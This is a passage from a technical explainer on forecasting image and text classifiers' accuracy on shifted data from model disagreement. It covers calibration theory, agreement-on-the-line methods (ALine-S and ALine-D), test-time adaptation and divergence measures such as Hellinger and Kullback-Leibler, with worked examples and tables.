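The error rate of one random network is also 0.32. The network is wrong with probability 0.2 on the 80 percent of photographs that show ships, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and with probability 0.8 on the 20 percent that show airplanes, which contributes another 0.16. If the vote share is q instead of 0.8, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 2q(1 − q). Because the two rates are equal at every vote share, they are equal for the whole dataset.

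This is the error rate of a single network. A majority vote of the ensemble would label all these photographs as ships and be wrong on only 20 percent of them.

For more than two classes, Jiang and colleagues need a weaker condition, which pools the classes. Let n(q) be the average number of classes per input that have vote share q, and let r(q) be the share of inputs whose true class has vote share q. If vₖ is the vote share of class k for some input, two random networks disagree on that input with probability Σₖ vₖ(1 − vₖ), and one random network is wrong with a probability of 1 minus the vote share of the true class. Averaging over inputs gives

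disagreement = Σ q(1 − q) n(q)

error rate = Σ (1 − q) r(q)

with both sums over all values of q. (If vote shares vary continuously, the sums become integrals.) The condition, class-aggregated calibration, is that r(q) = q · n(q) for every q. Substituting this into the second line gives the first. The proof makes no assumption about the kind of classifier, the source of randomness or the distribution of the training data. It applies to shifted data too, provided the ensemble is calibrated there.

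The equality can also hold without calibration. Jiang and colleagues give a two-class example, restated here with ships and airplanes. Suppose ship gets 10 percent of the votes on half of the photographs and 20 percent on the other half, but ships actually make up 25 percent of the first half and none of the second. The networks are wrong on 30 percent of the first half and disagree on 18 percent of it. On the second half, they are wrong on 20 percent and disagree on 32 percent. Error and disagreement both average 25 percent, although the votes are not calibrated on either half.

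### How far imperfect calibration can separate them

Class-aggregated calibration error measures how far the ensemble is from meeting the condition:

calibration error = Σ |r(q) − q · n(q)|

Subtracting the formula for disagreement from the formula for the error rate gives

error rate − disagreement = Σ (1 − q) [r(q) − q · n(q)]

Each factor 1 − q lies between 0 and 1, so it can't increase the size of a term, and terms with opposite signs can only cancel. The gap between error and disagreement is therefore never larger than the calibration error.

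The next table returns to the photographs that 80 percent of the networks label ship and 20 percent label airplane, and varies the share that actually show ships.

| Photographs that show ships | Disagreement | Error rate | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.2 |

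The votes don't change from row to row, so the disagreement doesn't either. The last two rows correspond to the failures on PACS, where the networks agreed with each other more often than with the labels.

Jiang and colleagues measured the calibration error of ensembles of 100 networks on CIFAR-10. When the networks differed in both data and initial weights, the calibration error was 0.044 and the gap between disagreement and error was 0.012. When only the initial weights differed, these rose to 0.098 and 0.030. The calibration error was more than three times the gap in both cases. For networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons, the calibration error was 1.07, which is uninformative as a bound on the gap because two rates between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

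The theorem concerns averages over many networks, but the forecaster may have only two. An ensemble of two is very badly calibrated because its vote shares can only be 0, one half or 1. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.42. A single pair still gives a good estimate because disagreement varies little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points in these tests. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, describe the reason for this small variation as an open problem.

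The theorem also doesn't explain why ensembles of networks should be calibrated. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, derive the equality without assuming calibration. They define a feature as a direction along which the activity in a network's last internal layer varies strongly, and they looked for features that 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 had in common. A few features appeared in many images, but most were rare. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it. Images with few features tended to get more confident predictions.

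From these observations, the researchers built a simplified mathematical model in which each image has either a few common features or many rare ones, and networks learn features according to how often they occur. The model gives formulas for accuracy and agreement, and can explain why the two are nearly equal on natural images. It also predicts that merging classes or changing the mix of data can break the equality, and the researchers used it to construct natural data distributions where the equality fails. The model assumes the observed pattern of feature learning rather than deriving it from the training process.

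*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that the earlier studies of agreement and accuracy do not give conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theorem is of little practical help. To use disagreement in place of the error rate on foggy photographs, a forecaster has to know that the ensemble is calibrated on them. Checking this means comparing the ensemble's vote shares with the true classes, which requires the missing labels. With those labels, the forecaster could compute the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the objection, though they suggest that calibration can be assumed on data like the training set.

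Kirsch and Gal also consider the theorem less surprising than it looks. If the true classes occurred in the proportions of the votes, a random network's expected error on an input would be Σₖ vₖ(1 − vₖ), which is also the formula for the expected disagreement. Disagreement is thus the ensemble's prediction of its error, and assuming class-aggregated calibration comes close to assuming that this prediction is right on average. Kirsch and Gal use this to give a much shorter proof. They also show that the calibration error can be at most 2, because r(q) and q · n(q) each add up to 1, whereas Jiang and colleagues had allowed it to be as large as the number of classes.

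On this view, forecasts from disagreement have the same weakness as forecasts from average confidence, because both depend on calibration holding on the target data. An ensemble's vote shares may still be better calibrated than one network's probabilities.

The forecaster could avoid needing target labels by measuring calibration on source data and assuming that it stays the same on the target data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For the shifted data they used CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least, then added images in order of increasing disagreement and measured calibration at each step.

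Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on the CIFAR-10 test images, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. This was true of all three measures of calibration error. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, and on PACS with networks adapted to photographs and tested on the other three styles. Using the networks' full probabilities instead of only their top classes gave a better calibrated ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

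The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with the earlier finding that error and disagreement nearly match there, because that finding concerned the whole test set and the low-disagreement images are only part of it. It also shows that good calibration on images that are easy for the networks is no evidence of good calibration on harder ones. The increase on CINIC-10 is more damaging to the theorem's practical use, because it means a bound calculated on source data can be too small for the target.

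The error rate in these experiments still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off while the calibration errors kept growing. Kirsch and Gal rule out the explanation that too few high-disagreement images were added to change the averages much on CINIC-10, since the first step contained 50,000 images and each later one added about 10,000. They conclude that calibration does not explain the relation. The bound permits a larger gap as calibration worsens, but it does not explain why the gap stays nearly constant.

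A forecaster can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed amount to the disagreement, because on PACS the gap ranged from almost nothing to 47 points depending on the two styles. Choosing the best of several models is easier, because it only requires ranking them correctly. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well networks are ranked by the method of Baek and colleagues, which forecasts accuracy from the agreement among many models. The correlation between the forecast order and the true order was 0.91 on PACS and 0.79 on CINIC-10. On tissue images from different hospitals it was −0.64, so networks that ranked higher tended to be less accurate.

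## A line fitted through the agreement of many models

When two networks share mistakes on the target data, they disagree less often than they err. A forecaster with many models can instead measure how much the models' agreement falls from source to target, and assume that accuracy falls in the same way. This approach builds on a regularity in accuracy itself.

### The accuracy line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for more than 3,000 models. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. R squared was 0.990 for 790 models on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Most of the lines lay well below the diagonal, so target accuracy was lower than source accuracy but could be predicted from it.

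Logistic regression, nearest neighbours and other older methods lay on the same lines as neural networks. Training a model for longer, changing its settings or giving it more data moved it along the same line. But networks pretrained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed a separate line closer to the diagonal, perhaps because they had never been fitted to the source data.

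The line can slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. The model with the best source accuracy would then be a poor choice for the target.

A forecaster who knows the line can forecast a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy alone. But fitting the line requires the target accuracies of several models, and measuring those requires labelled target data.

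### The probit transform

Miller and colleagues applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies before fitting their lines. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 89 to 99 percent adds 1.10, compared with 0.25 for a rise from 50 to 60 percent. Transformed accuracies have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line fitted to them can never forecast an accuracy above 100 percent or below 0.

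A simple case shows why this scale might produce straight lines. Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier computes the score θᵀx and predicts the class from its sign. For inputs of class 1, the score is normally distributed with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation √(θᵀΣθ), and the classifier is right when the score is positive. By symmetry the other class gives the same result, so

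source accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ))

Now suppose the shift multiplies the class means by α and the spread around them by γ. The fraction inside Φ is then multiplied by α/γ, which gives

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

The ratio α/γ does not depend on θ, so every linear classifier lies on the same line. If the spread doubles and the means stay the same, the slope is 0.5, and a classifier with 97.7 percent accuracy on the source data drops to 84.1 percent on the shifted data.

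The derivation fails if the shift changes the shape of the spread as well as its size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The linear fit had an R squared of 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. The theory still only partly explains real shifts, because its lines pass through the origin and the fitted ones usually do not.

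### Agreement follows nearly the same line

Baek and colleagues replaced each model's accuracy with the agreement between a pair of models, which can be computed without labels. Agreement is 1 minus the pair's top-class disagreement. They plotted source agreement against target agreement, again after the probit transform. When the accuracies of neural networks lay on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The networks in a pair could have quite different designs.

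| Target data | Accuracy line: slope | Accuracy line: intercept | Agreement line: slope | Agreement line: intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.857 | −0.205 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.839 | −0.226 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.972 | −0.274 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.870 | −0.239 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.766 | −0.266 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.954 | −0.121 |

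The first three target sets are new collections of images, made by imitating how the original test set was made. R squared was at least 0.974 for all twelve lines. To test whether the slopes differed, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of ten models for each shift and compared the two slopes within each group. The difference was statistically significant only on CIFAR-10.2.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

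Baek and colleagues turned the match into two forecasting procedures. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the source data and on the unlabelled target data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a line by least squares, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
4. Use this line for accuracy: forecast = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

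For a network with 94 percent source accuracy, the probit of 0.94 is 1.555. The agreement line for fog in the table gives 0.870 × 1.555 − 0.239 = 1.114, and Φ(1.114) is 0.867, so the forecast is 86.7 percent. The accuracy line, which the forecaster could not have fitted without labels, gives 0.834 × 1.555 − 0.228 = 1.069, or 85.7 percent, which is one percentage point lower. On CIFAR-10.2, the same calculation gives 86.0 percent from the agreement line and 81.8 percent from the accuracy line, a difference of about 4 points.

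ALine-S gives the same forecast to any two models with equal source accuracy, even if they behave very differently on the target. If the line slopes upwards, ALine-S also ranks models in the same order as their source accuracies.

ALine-D makes direct use of each model's agreements on the target. For models i and j, let sᵢ and sⱼ be their source accuracies and tᵢ and tⱼ their unknown target accuracies, all after the probit transform. Let gᵢⱼ and hᵢⱼ be the pair's transformed agreement on source and target. If both models lie on the accuracy line, so does their average:

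(tᵢ + tⱼ)/2 = a · (sᵢ + sⱼ)/2 + b

If the pair also lies on the agreement line, then hᵢⱼ = a · gᵢⱼ + b. Subtracting this from the first equation removes b:

(tᵢ + tⱼ)/2 = hᵢⱼ + a · [(sᵢ + sⱼ)/2 − gᵢⱼ]

The forecaster can calculate everything on the right-hand side. The term in square brackets corrects for any gap between accuracy and agreement on the source data.

Each pair of models supplies one such equation. Two models give one equation with two unknowns, which determines the average of the unknowns but not their individual values. Three models give three equations with three unknowns and a single solution, so three is the minimum. Twenty models give 190 equations with 20 unknowns. These will not all hold exactly, so ALine-D finds the target accuracies that fit them best by least squares. Applying Φ converts the results back into percentages.

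Suppose three networks, A, B and C, each have 94 percent source accuracy, and each pair agrees on 94 percent of the source data. The terms in square brackets are then zero. On foggy images, A and B agree 88 percent of the time, but C agrees with each of them only 85 percent of the time. The probits are 1.175 for A–B and 1.036 for the other two pairs. Adding the equations for A–C and B–C and subtracting the one for A–B gives C a forecast probit accuracy of 1.036 + 1.036 − 1.175 = 0.898, or 81.5 percent accuracy. The forecast for A and B is 88 percent each. With the fog line, ALine-S would forecast 86.7 percent for all three.

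The lower forecast for C is reasonable if C's extra disagreements come from its own mistakes. But if they arise because A and B share mistakes that C avoids, ALine-D gives the lower forecast to the wrong network.

### Errors on shifts where the line holds

Baek and colleagues compared the two procedures with forecasting from confidence and with using agreement itself as the forecast. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for eight shifts where agreement was strongly linear.

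| Target data | ALine-D | ALine-S | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, altered colour saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 4.14 |
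| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Cell images from new laboratory batches | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |

ALine-D also had a smaller error than average confidence on all eight shifts. Its lead over thresholded confidence was usually small, and thresholded confidence did better on two shifts. The difference was a hundredth of a point on snow, but on ImageNetV2 thresholded confidence had little more than half the error of ALine-D. The comparison slightly favours the confidence methods because Baek and colleagues report the better of those methods' results with and without temperature scaling, and a forecaster without labels could not tell which was better.

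Thresholded confidence gave its least accurate forecasts for models with low target accuracy, while ALine-D was about equally accurate for good and bad models. This difference matters most to a forecaster worried about a large drop in accuracy. Using agreement alone was much less accurate than either ALine procedure, which suggests that the forecasts' accuracy comes from the fitted line rather than the raw agreement.

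The procedures don't need hundreds of models. On foggy images, ALine-D's average error was below 1.8 points with three models, and on ImageNetV2 it started at about 2.5 points. Adding models did not always reduce the error. A set of mixed designs gave better forecasts than a set of one design on CIFAR-10.1 and fog, but worse ones on the satellite images.

A forecaster with a single network can save copies of it during training and treat them as separate models. With copies of one ResNet18 saved every five passes through the training data, ALine-D's error on CIFAR-10.1 was 2.19 points. With copies of a ResNet50, its error on ImageNetV2 was 3.61 points. Both errors are larger than with independently trained models, but the copies require almost no extra training.

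Yu and colleagues ran a broader test, ODP-Bench, which covers ten methods, 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they measured how well a method ranked the models by accuracy, and called the method effective if its rank correlation with true accuracy exceeded 0.7. The agreement line was effective on 20 of the datasets, more than any other method, and thresholded confidence was effective on 19. This tests only the ranking, not how close the forecast percentages are to the true accuracy.

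### Testing the line without labels

A forecaster can check in advance whether agreement is linear by computing the R squared of the fitted agreement line, which needs no target labels. In the experiments by Baek and colleagues, R squared was low on the two main shifts where accuracy was not linear either, tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam). The closer R squared was to 1, the more closely the agreement and accuracy lines matched. The confidence methods in the comparison have no such check.

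A low R squared is a good reason to distrust the forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong when R squared is high. Concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label, can disrupt the accuracy line without affecting the agreement line.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for random features models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer. The models predicted a number instead of a class, and Lee and colleagues measured both error and disagreement by squared differences. On shrunken ImageNet pictures with added corruption and on tissue slides, disagreement followed a line but error did not clearly do so. They attribute this to concept shift.

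They also proved when a line should appear in such models if the inputs are normally distributed and only their covariance changes. With more random features than training examples and no penalty on large weights, source and target disagreement have an exactly linear relation as the number of features varies. A penalty makes the relation approximate. The linear relation disappears if there are fewer features than examples, or if the two models share their random first layer and differ only in their training data.

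Where the lines for error and disagreement exist, they have the same slope but can have different intercepts. A similar mismatch would affect ALine-S's forecasts. If the fog line's intercept were off by 0.1, the forecast for the network with 94 percent source accuracy would change by about 2 points.

### Why the match is still an empirical finding

The accuracy line does not imply the agreement line. If agreement equalled accuracy on both source and target, as it nearly does on unshifted data for networks trained alike, the two lines would coincide automatically. But Baek and colleagues paired networks of different designs, whose agreement usually differs from their average accuracy. The ALine-D equation, rearranged, shows what has to be true of such pairs:

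(tᵢ + tⱼ)/2 − hᵢⱼ = a · [(sᵢ + sⱼ)/2 − gᵢⱼ]

The gap between accuracy and agreement on the target must be *a* times the gap on the source. This relation held for pairs of both accurate and inaccurate networks. Neither the calibration theorem for networks trained alike nor Miller and colleagues' derivation, which concerns only accuracy, explains it. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) notes that the extra conditions needed for agreement are poorly understood even for linear classifiers and normally distributed data.

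Results from other kinds of model are further evidence that the match is not mathematically necessary. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and several other methods lay on the same accuracy line as the neural networks. Their agreement often followed a line too, but with a different slope and intercept, so ALine-S would have given wrong forecasts. The random features models were a partial exception, with a similar slope on CIFAR-10.2.

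*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena and colleagues, 2024) later found matching lines for linear classifiers when the inputs were features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. Linear classifiers on raw pixels had not shown the match. The match therefore seems to depend on the classifier's inputs as well as on whether the classifier is a neural network.

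### Foundation models need different starting heads

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data. Developers adapt it to a task with a little further training, called fine-tuning, and usually add a new final layer, the head, that turns the network's features into class scores. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model start from the same weights and change little, so they may make the same mistakes on the target data.

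Saxena and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time: the head's initial weights, the order of the training data, or which tenth of the data each copy received. They then applied ALine-D. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors, not errors in percentage points.

| What differed between the copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
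|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial head | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Data order | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Data subset | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

Only different initial heads reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two sources of randomness, the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal. The copies agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, although their accuracy had fallen, so ALine forecasts would be too high. The R squared check would not reveal this, because agreement was still linear.

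For networks trained from scratch, by contrast, training on different data gave the closest match between disagreement and error on unshifted images. Saxena and colleagues suggest the difference arises because light fine-tuning lets the copies diverge less, but they have no theory of why the head matters so much.

Combining different foundation models is another way to get variety. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families and found that all of them followed the same accuracy line, with a matching agreement line. For questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's error was 3.61 percent, against 24.35 percent for thresholded confidence. The comparison is imperfect because thresholded confidence could forecast only the share of exactly correct answers, whereas ALine-D could forecast F1, which gives partial credit.

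Results on images were more mixed. On ImageNetV2, thresholded confidence was again better, with an error of 3.02 percent against 8.44. On satellite images, ALine-S had an error of 7.29 percent and ALine-D 14.26, so the more elaborate procedure is not always more accurate. Neither was reliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

### Adapting the networks to the target data

Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation can strengthen the linear trends on shifts where they had been weak. This method adjusts a trained network to the unlabelled target data while classifying them. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal activity using averages recorded during training. The simplest form of adaptation replaces those averages with ones from the target data. Another form, called TENT, also adjusts the layers to make the network's predictions more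 confident.

On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, R squared was below 0.4 for both accuracy and agreement before adaptation and about 1 after adaptation with TENT. ALine's forecasting error fell from more than 10 points to 2.34. The next table gives errors in points, averaged over the corruptions in each collection.

| | Original networks: thresholded confidence | Original networks: ALine-D | After TENT: thresholded confidence | After TENT: ALine-D |
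|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 8.31 | 5.87 | 4.25 | 0.77 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 5.05 | 7.22 | 6.60 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 3.95 | 5.95 | 5.98 | 4.57 |

Before adaptation, thresholded confidence did better than ALine-D on two of the three collections, so ALine-D's good results on fog and snow do not extend to corruptions in general. After adaptation, ALine-D was better on all three, though the improvement on ImageNet was small. These later forecasts are for the adapted networks, so they are of little use to someone who intends to keep using the original network.

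Adaptation usually improves accuracy, but this doesn't explain why the lines become straighter. On ImageNet images with one kind of noise, accuracy after adaptation was still about 40 percentage points lower than on clean images, yet the plotted points lay close to a line. Kim and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features of the networks' last internal layer, comparing clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. With TENT, the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy class averages, which is 1 for identical directions, rose from 0.69 to 0.99, and the similarity of the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97.

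After adaptation, the noise mainly changed the scale of the features, which is the condition in Miller and colleagues' derivation. The slope α/γ calculated from the features was 0.753, close to the fitted accuracy slope of 0.778. A method that adapted only the final classifier, not the features, gave a much weaker agreement line, with an R squared of 0.46.

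## What divergences record that the top class does not

The agreement line uses only whether each pair of models has the same top class on each input. Two models can share a top class and still give it very different probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of three models that predict the same class, two with a probability of 0.99 and the third with 0.2, and so have no top-class disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues instead measure divergence disagreement, the average divergence between two models' predictive distributions over a dataset. A divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Computing divergence disagreement requires the models' full probabilities but no labels.

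Suppose three models classify the same photograph, with these probabilities for ship, airplane and bird:

- A: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)
- B: (0.96, 0.02, 0.02)
- C: (0.40, 0.30, 0.30)

All three predict a ship, so no pair disagrees on the top class. But A and B are nearly certain, and C is close to guessing.

### Three divergences

Let p and q be two predictive distributions, with probabilities pₖ and qₖ for class k. The Hellinger distance is

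Hellinger = √(½ Σₖ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²)

The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the two models' predicted probabilities, scaled to have a maximum of 1. It reaches 1 when no class gets a nonzero probability from both models.

The other two measures build on the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The order of the distributions matters here. KL(A‖C) is 0.81, but KL(C‖A) is 1.68. Schirmer and colleagues use a symmetrised version, the average of the two directions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, instead of comparing them directly:

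Jensen-Shannon = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

With natural logarithms, the maximum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2, or about 0.693. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1, so values from different papers may need converting before they are compared.

| | Same top class? | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Symmetrised Kullback-Leibler |
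|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible range | | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.693 | 0 to infinity |
| A and B | yes | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| A and C | yes | 0.51 | 0.234 | 1.246 |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | no | 0.014 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |

All three measures place C much farther from A than B is, by a factor of about 12 for Hellinger, 133 for Jensen-Shannon and 175 for Kullback-Leibler. The size of this factor affects which inputs dominate an average. Suppose two models differ as little as A and B on 95 of 100 photographs, and as much as A and C on the other five. The 95 small differences make up 61 percent of the total Hellinger distance, but only 12 percent of the Jensen-Shannon total and 10 percent of the Kullback-Leibler total.

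The measures differ most when one model assigns almost no probability to a class and the other does not. In the next table, the first model always assigns 0.9 to ship and 0.1 to airplane, while the second model's probability for airplane shrinks towards zero.

| Second model's probability for airplane | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Symmetrised Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.156 | 0.022 | 0.108 |
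| 0.0001 | 0.220 | 0.036 | 0.350 |
| 0.000001 | 0.226 | 0.036 | 0.581 |
| 0 | 0.227 | 0.036 | infinite |

Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon level off, but Kullback-Leibler keeps growing, by about 0.115 for every further factor of ten. A softmax output is never exactly zero, but a computer can round a tiny one to zero, and one input where this happens makes the dataset's average Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite. Gillis and Trappenberg expect this instability to worsen under shift, when the models extrapolate independently, but they infer this from the formulas and did not test it.

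### The case for the top class

The two models in the last row of the first table have almost the same output, with a Hellinger distance of only 0.014, but they predict different classes, so at most one of them can be right. This difference matters for a forecast of accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the top class. The difference between A and C does not matter, since A, B and C are all right if the photograph shows a ship and all wrong otherwise.

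Changing the softmax temperature also changes the probabilities across a whole dataset without changing any prediction, because the order of the classes stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature T, which divides all the scores, increases the entropy of the output, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the same output without using the scores. The table applies this calculation to both models in each pair.

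| Temperature | Hellinger distance, A and C | Hellinger distance, (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.857 |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.140 |
| 1 (original outputs) | 0.514 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.349 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

The predicted classes are the same in every row, so accuracy and top-class disagreement are too. But the Hellinger distances change enough to reverse their order. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the distance between A and C but slightly increases the distance between A and B, from 0.042 to 0.050. A Hellinger disagreement of 0.3 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

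As the temperature approaches 0, each output loses its uncertainty and approaches a probability of 1 on its top class. The Hellinger distance between two models' outputs then approaches 0 if their top classes match and 1 if they differ. Hellinger disagreement, the average of this distance over a dataset, therefore approaches top-class disagreement.

Whether that doubt is useful for forecasting depends on the shift. If thickening fog makes the models less certain before it changes their top classes, divergences could register the change earlier. But they could also register changes in confidence that don't affect accuracy. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found that networks' probabilities can converge more than their top classes do. They trained several copies of a network for tabular data at different sizes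 and compared copies of the same size. Jensen-Shannon disagreement was 41 percent lower among copies with 9 million parameters than among copies with 1.5 million, while top-class disagreement was only about a fifth lower, at 5.9 percent compared with 7.5 percent.

### Divergence errors

The error rate is the natural counterpart of top-class disagreement, since both count mismatched classes. Schirmer and colleagues define a counterpart for each divergence too, called the divergence error. They write the true label as a distribution with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest, then average the divergence between this distribution and the model's output over a dataset.

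Let f be the probability that the model gives to the true class. In the Hellinger formula, the true class contributes (√f − 1)² to the sum. Every other class contributes its own probability, and these add up to 1 − f. The sum is therefore f − 2√f + 1 + 1 − f, or 2 − 2√f, which gives

Hellinger error = √(1 − √f)

The same substitution in the other two formulas gives

Jensen-Shannon error = ln 2 + ½ [f ln f − (1 + f) ln(1 + f)]

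Kullback-Leibler error = −ln f

The last of these is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise during training. Schirmer and colleagues point out that it depends only on the probability of the true class. Algebraically, the same is true of all three errors, so how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes does not affect them.

| Probability of the true class, f | Hellinger error | Jensen-Shannon error | Kullback-Leibler error |
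|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.216 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.274 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.526 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.693 | 9.21 |

All three errors fall as f rises, so they rank individual outputs in the same order. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists both log loss and Jensen-Shannon divergence as ways to find mislabelled examples. For a single model's outputs, the two must flag the same examples. The errors behave differently when averaged, because one confident mistake can dominate the average log loss. Among 100 photographs, one with f = 0.0001 adds 0.092 to the average log loss, but no photograph can add more than 0.01 to the average Hellinger error.

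None of the three errors determines accuracy. With f = 0.40, the output (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) is right and the output (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) is wrong, but their divergence errors are equal. A low average error does limit how many answers can be wrong. An answer can be wrong only if f is at most 0.5, since some other class must have at least as much probability. Each wrong answer therefore adds at least 0.54 to the Hellinger total, so an average Hellinger error of 0.054 means at most 10 percent of answers are wrong.

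A model can have a larger divergence error than another and still be more accurate. Suppose one model gives the true class a probability of 0.40 on every photograph and each of the two wrong classes 0.30. It is always right, but its average log loss is 0.92. A second model gives the true class 0.98 on nine photographs out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. Its accuracy is only 90 percent, but its average log loss is 0.48, and its other two errors are also lower. Guo and colleagues observed a similar pattern in the development of neural networks, whose probabilistic error worsened while their classification error improved. A line fitted to divergence disagreement forecasts a divergence error, so forecasting accuracy takes a further step.

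The Kullback-Leibler disagreement averages both directions of the divergence, but the error uses only KL(label‖output). The reverse direction, KL(output‖label), divides by the label's zeros and is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a wrong class. A very confident second model is almost a label, so comparing a model with it should resemble comparing the model with the label. This holds for Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon, whose values in the bottom row of the table with the shrinking probability, 0.227 and 0.036, exactly equal the errors of the output (0.9, 0.1) on a photograph of a ship. The Kullback-Leibler error for the same output is 0.105, but the symmetrised divergence is already 0.581 when the second model gives the airplane a probability of one in a million.

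### The part of the error that disagreement leaves out

Under suitable calibration, the rate at which networks trained the same way disagree on the top class equals their error rate. This equality does not hold when a divergence measures both disagreement and error, even if the models' average prediction is exactly right. A short derivation for two models and the log loss shows why.

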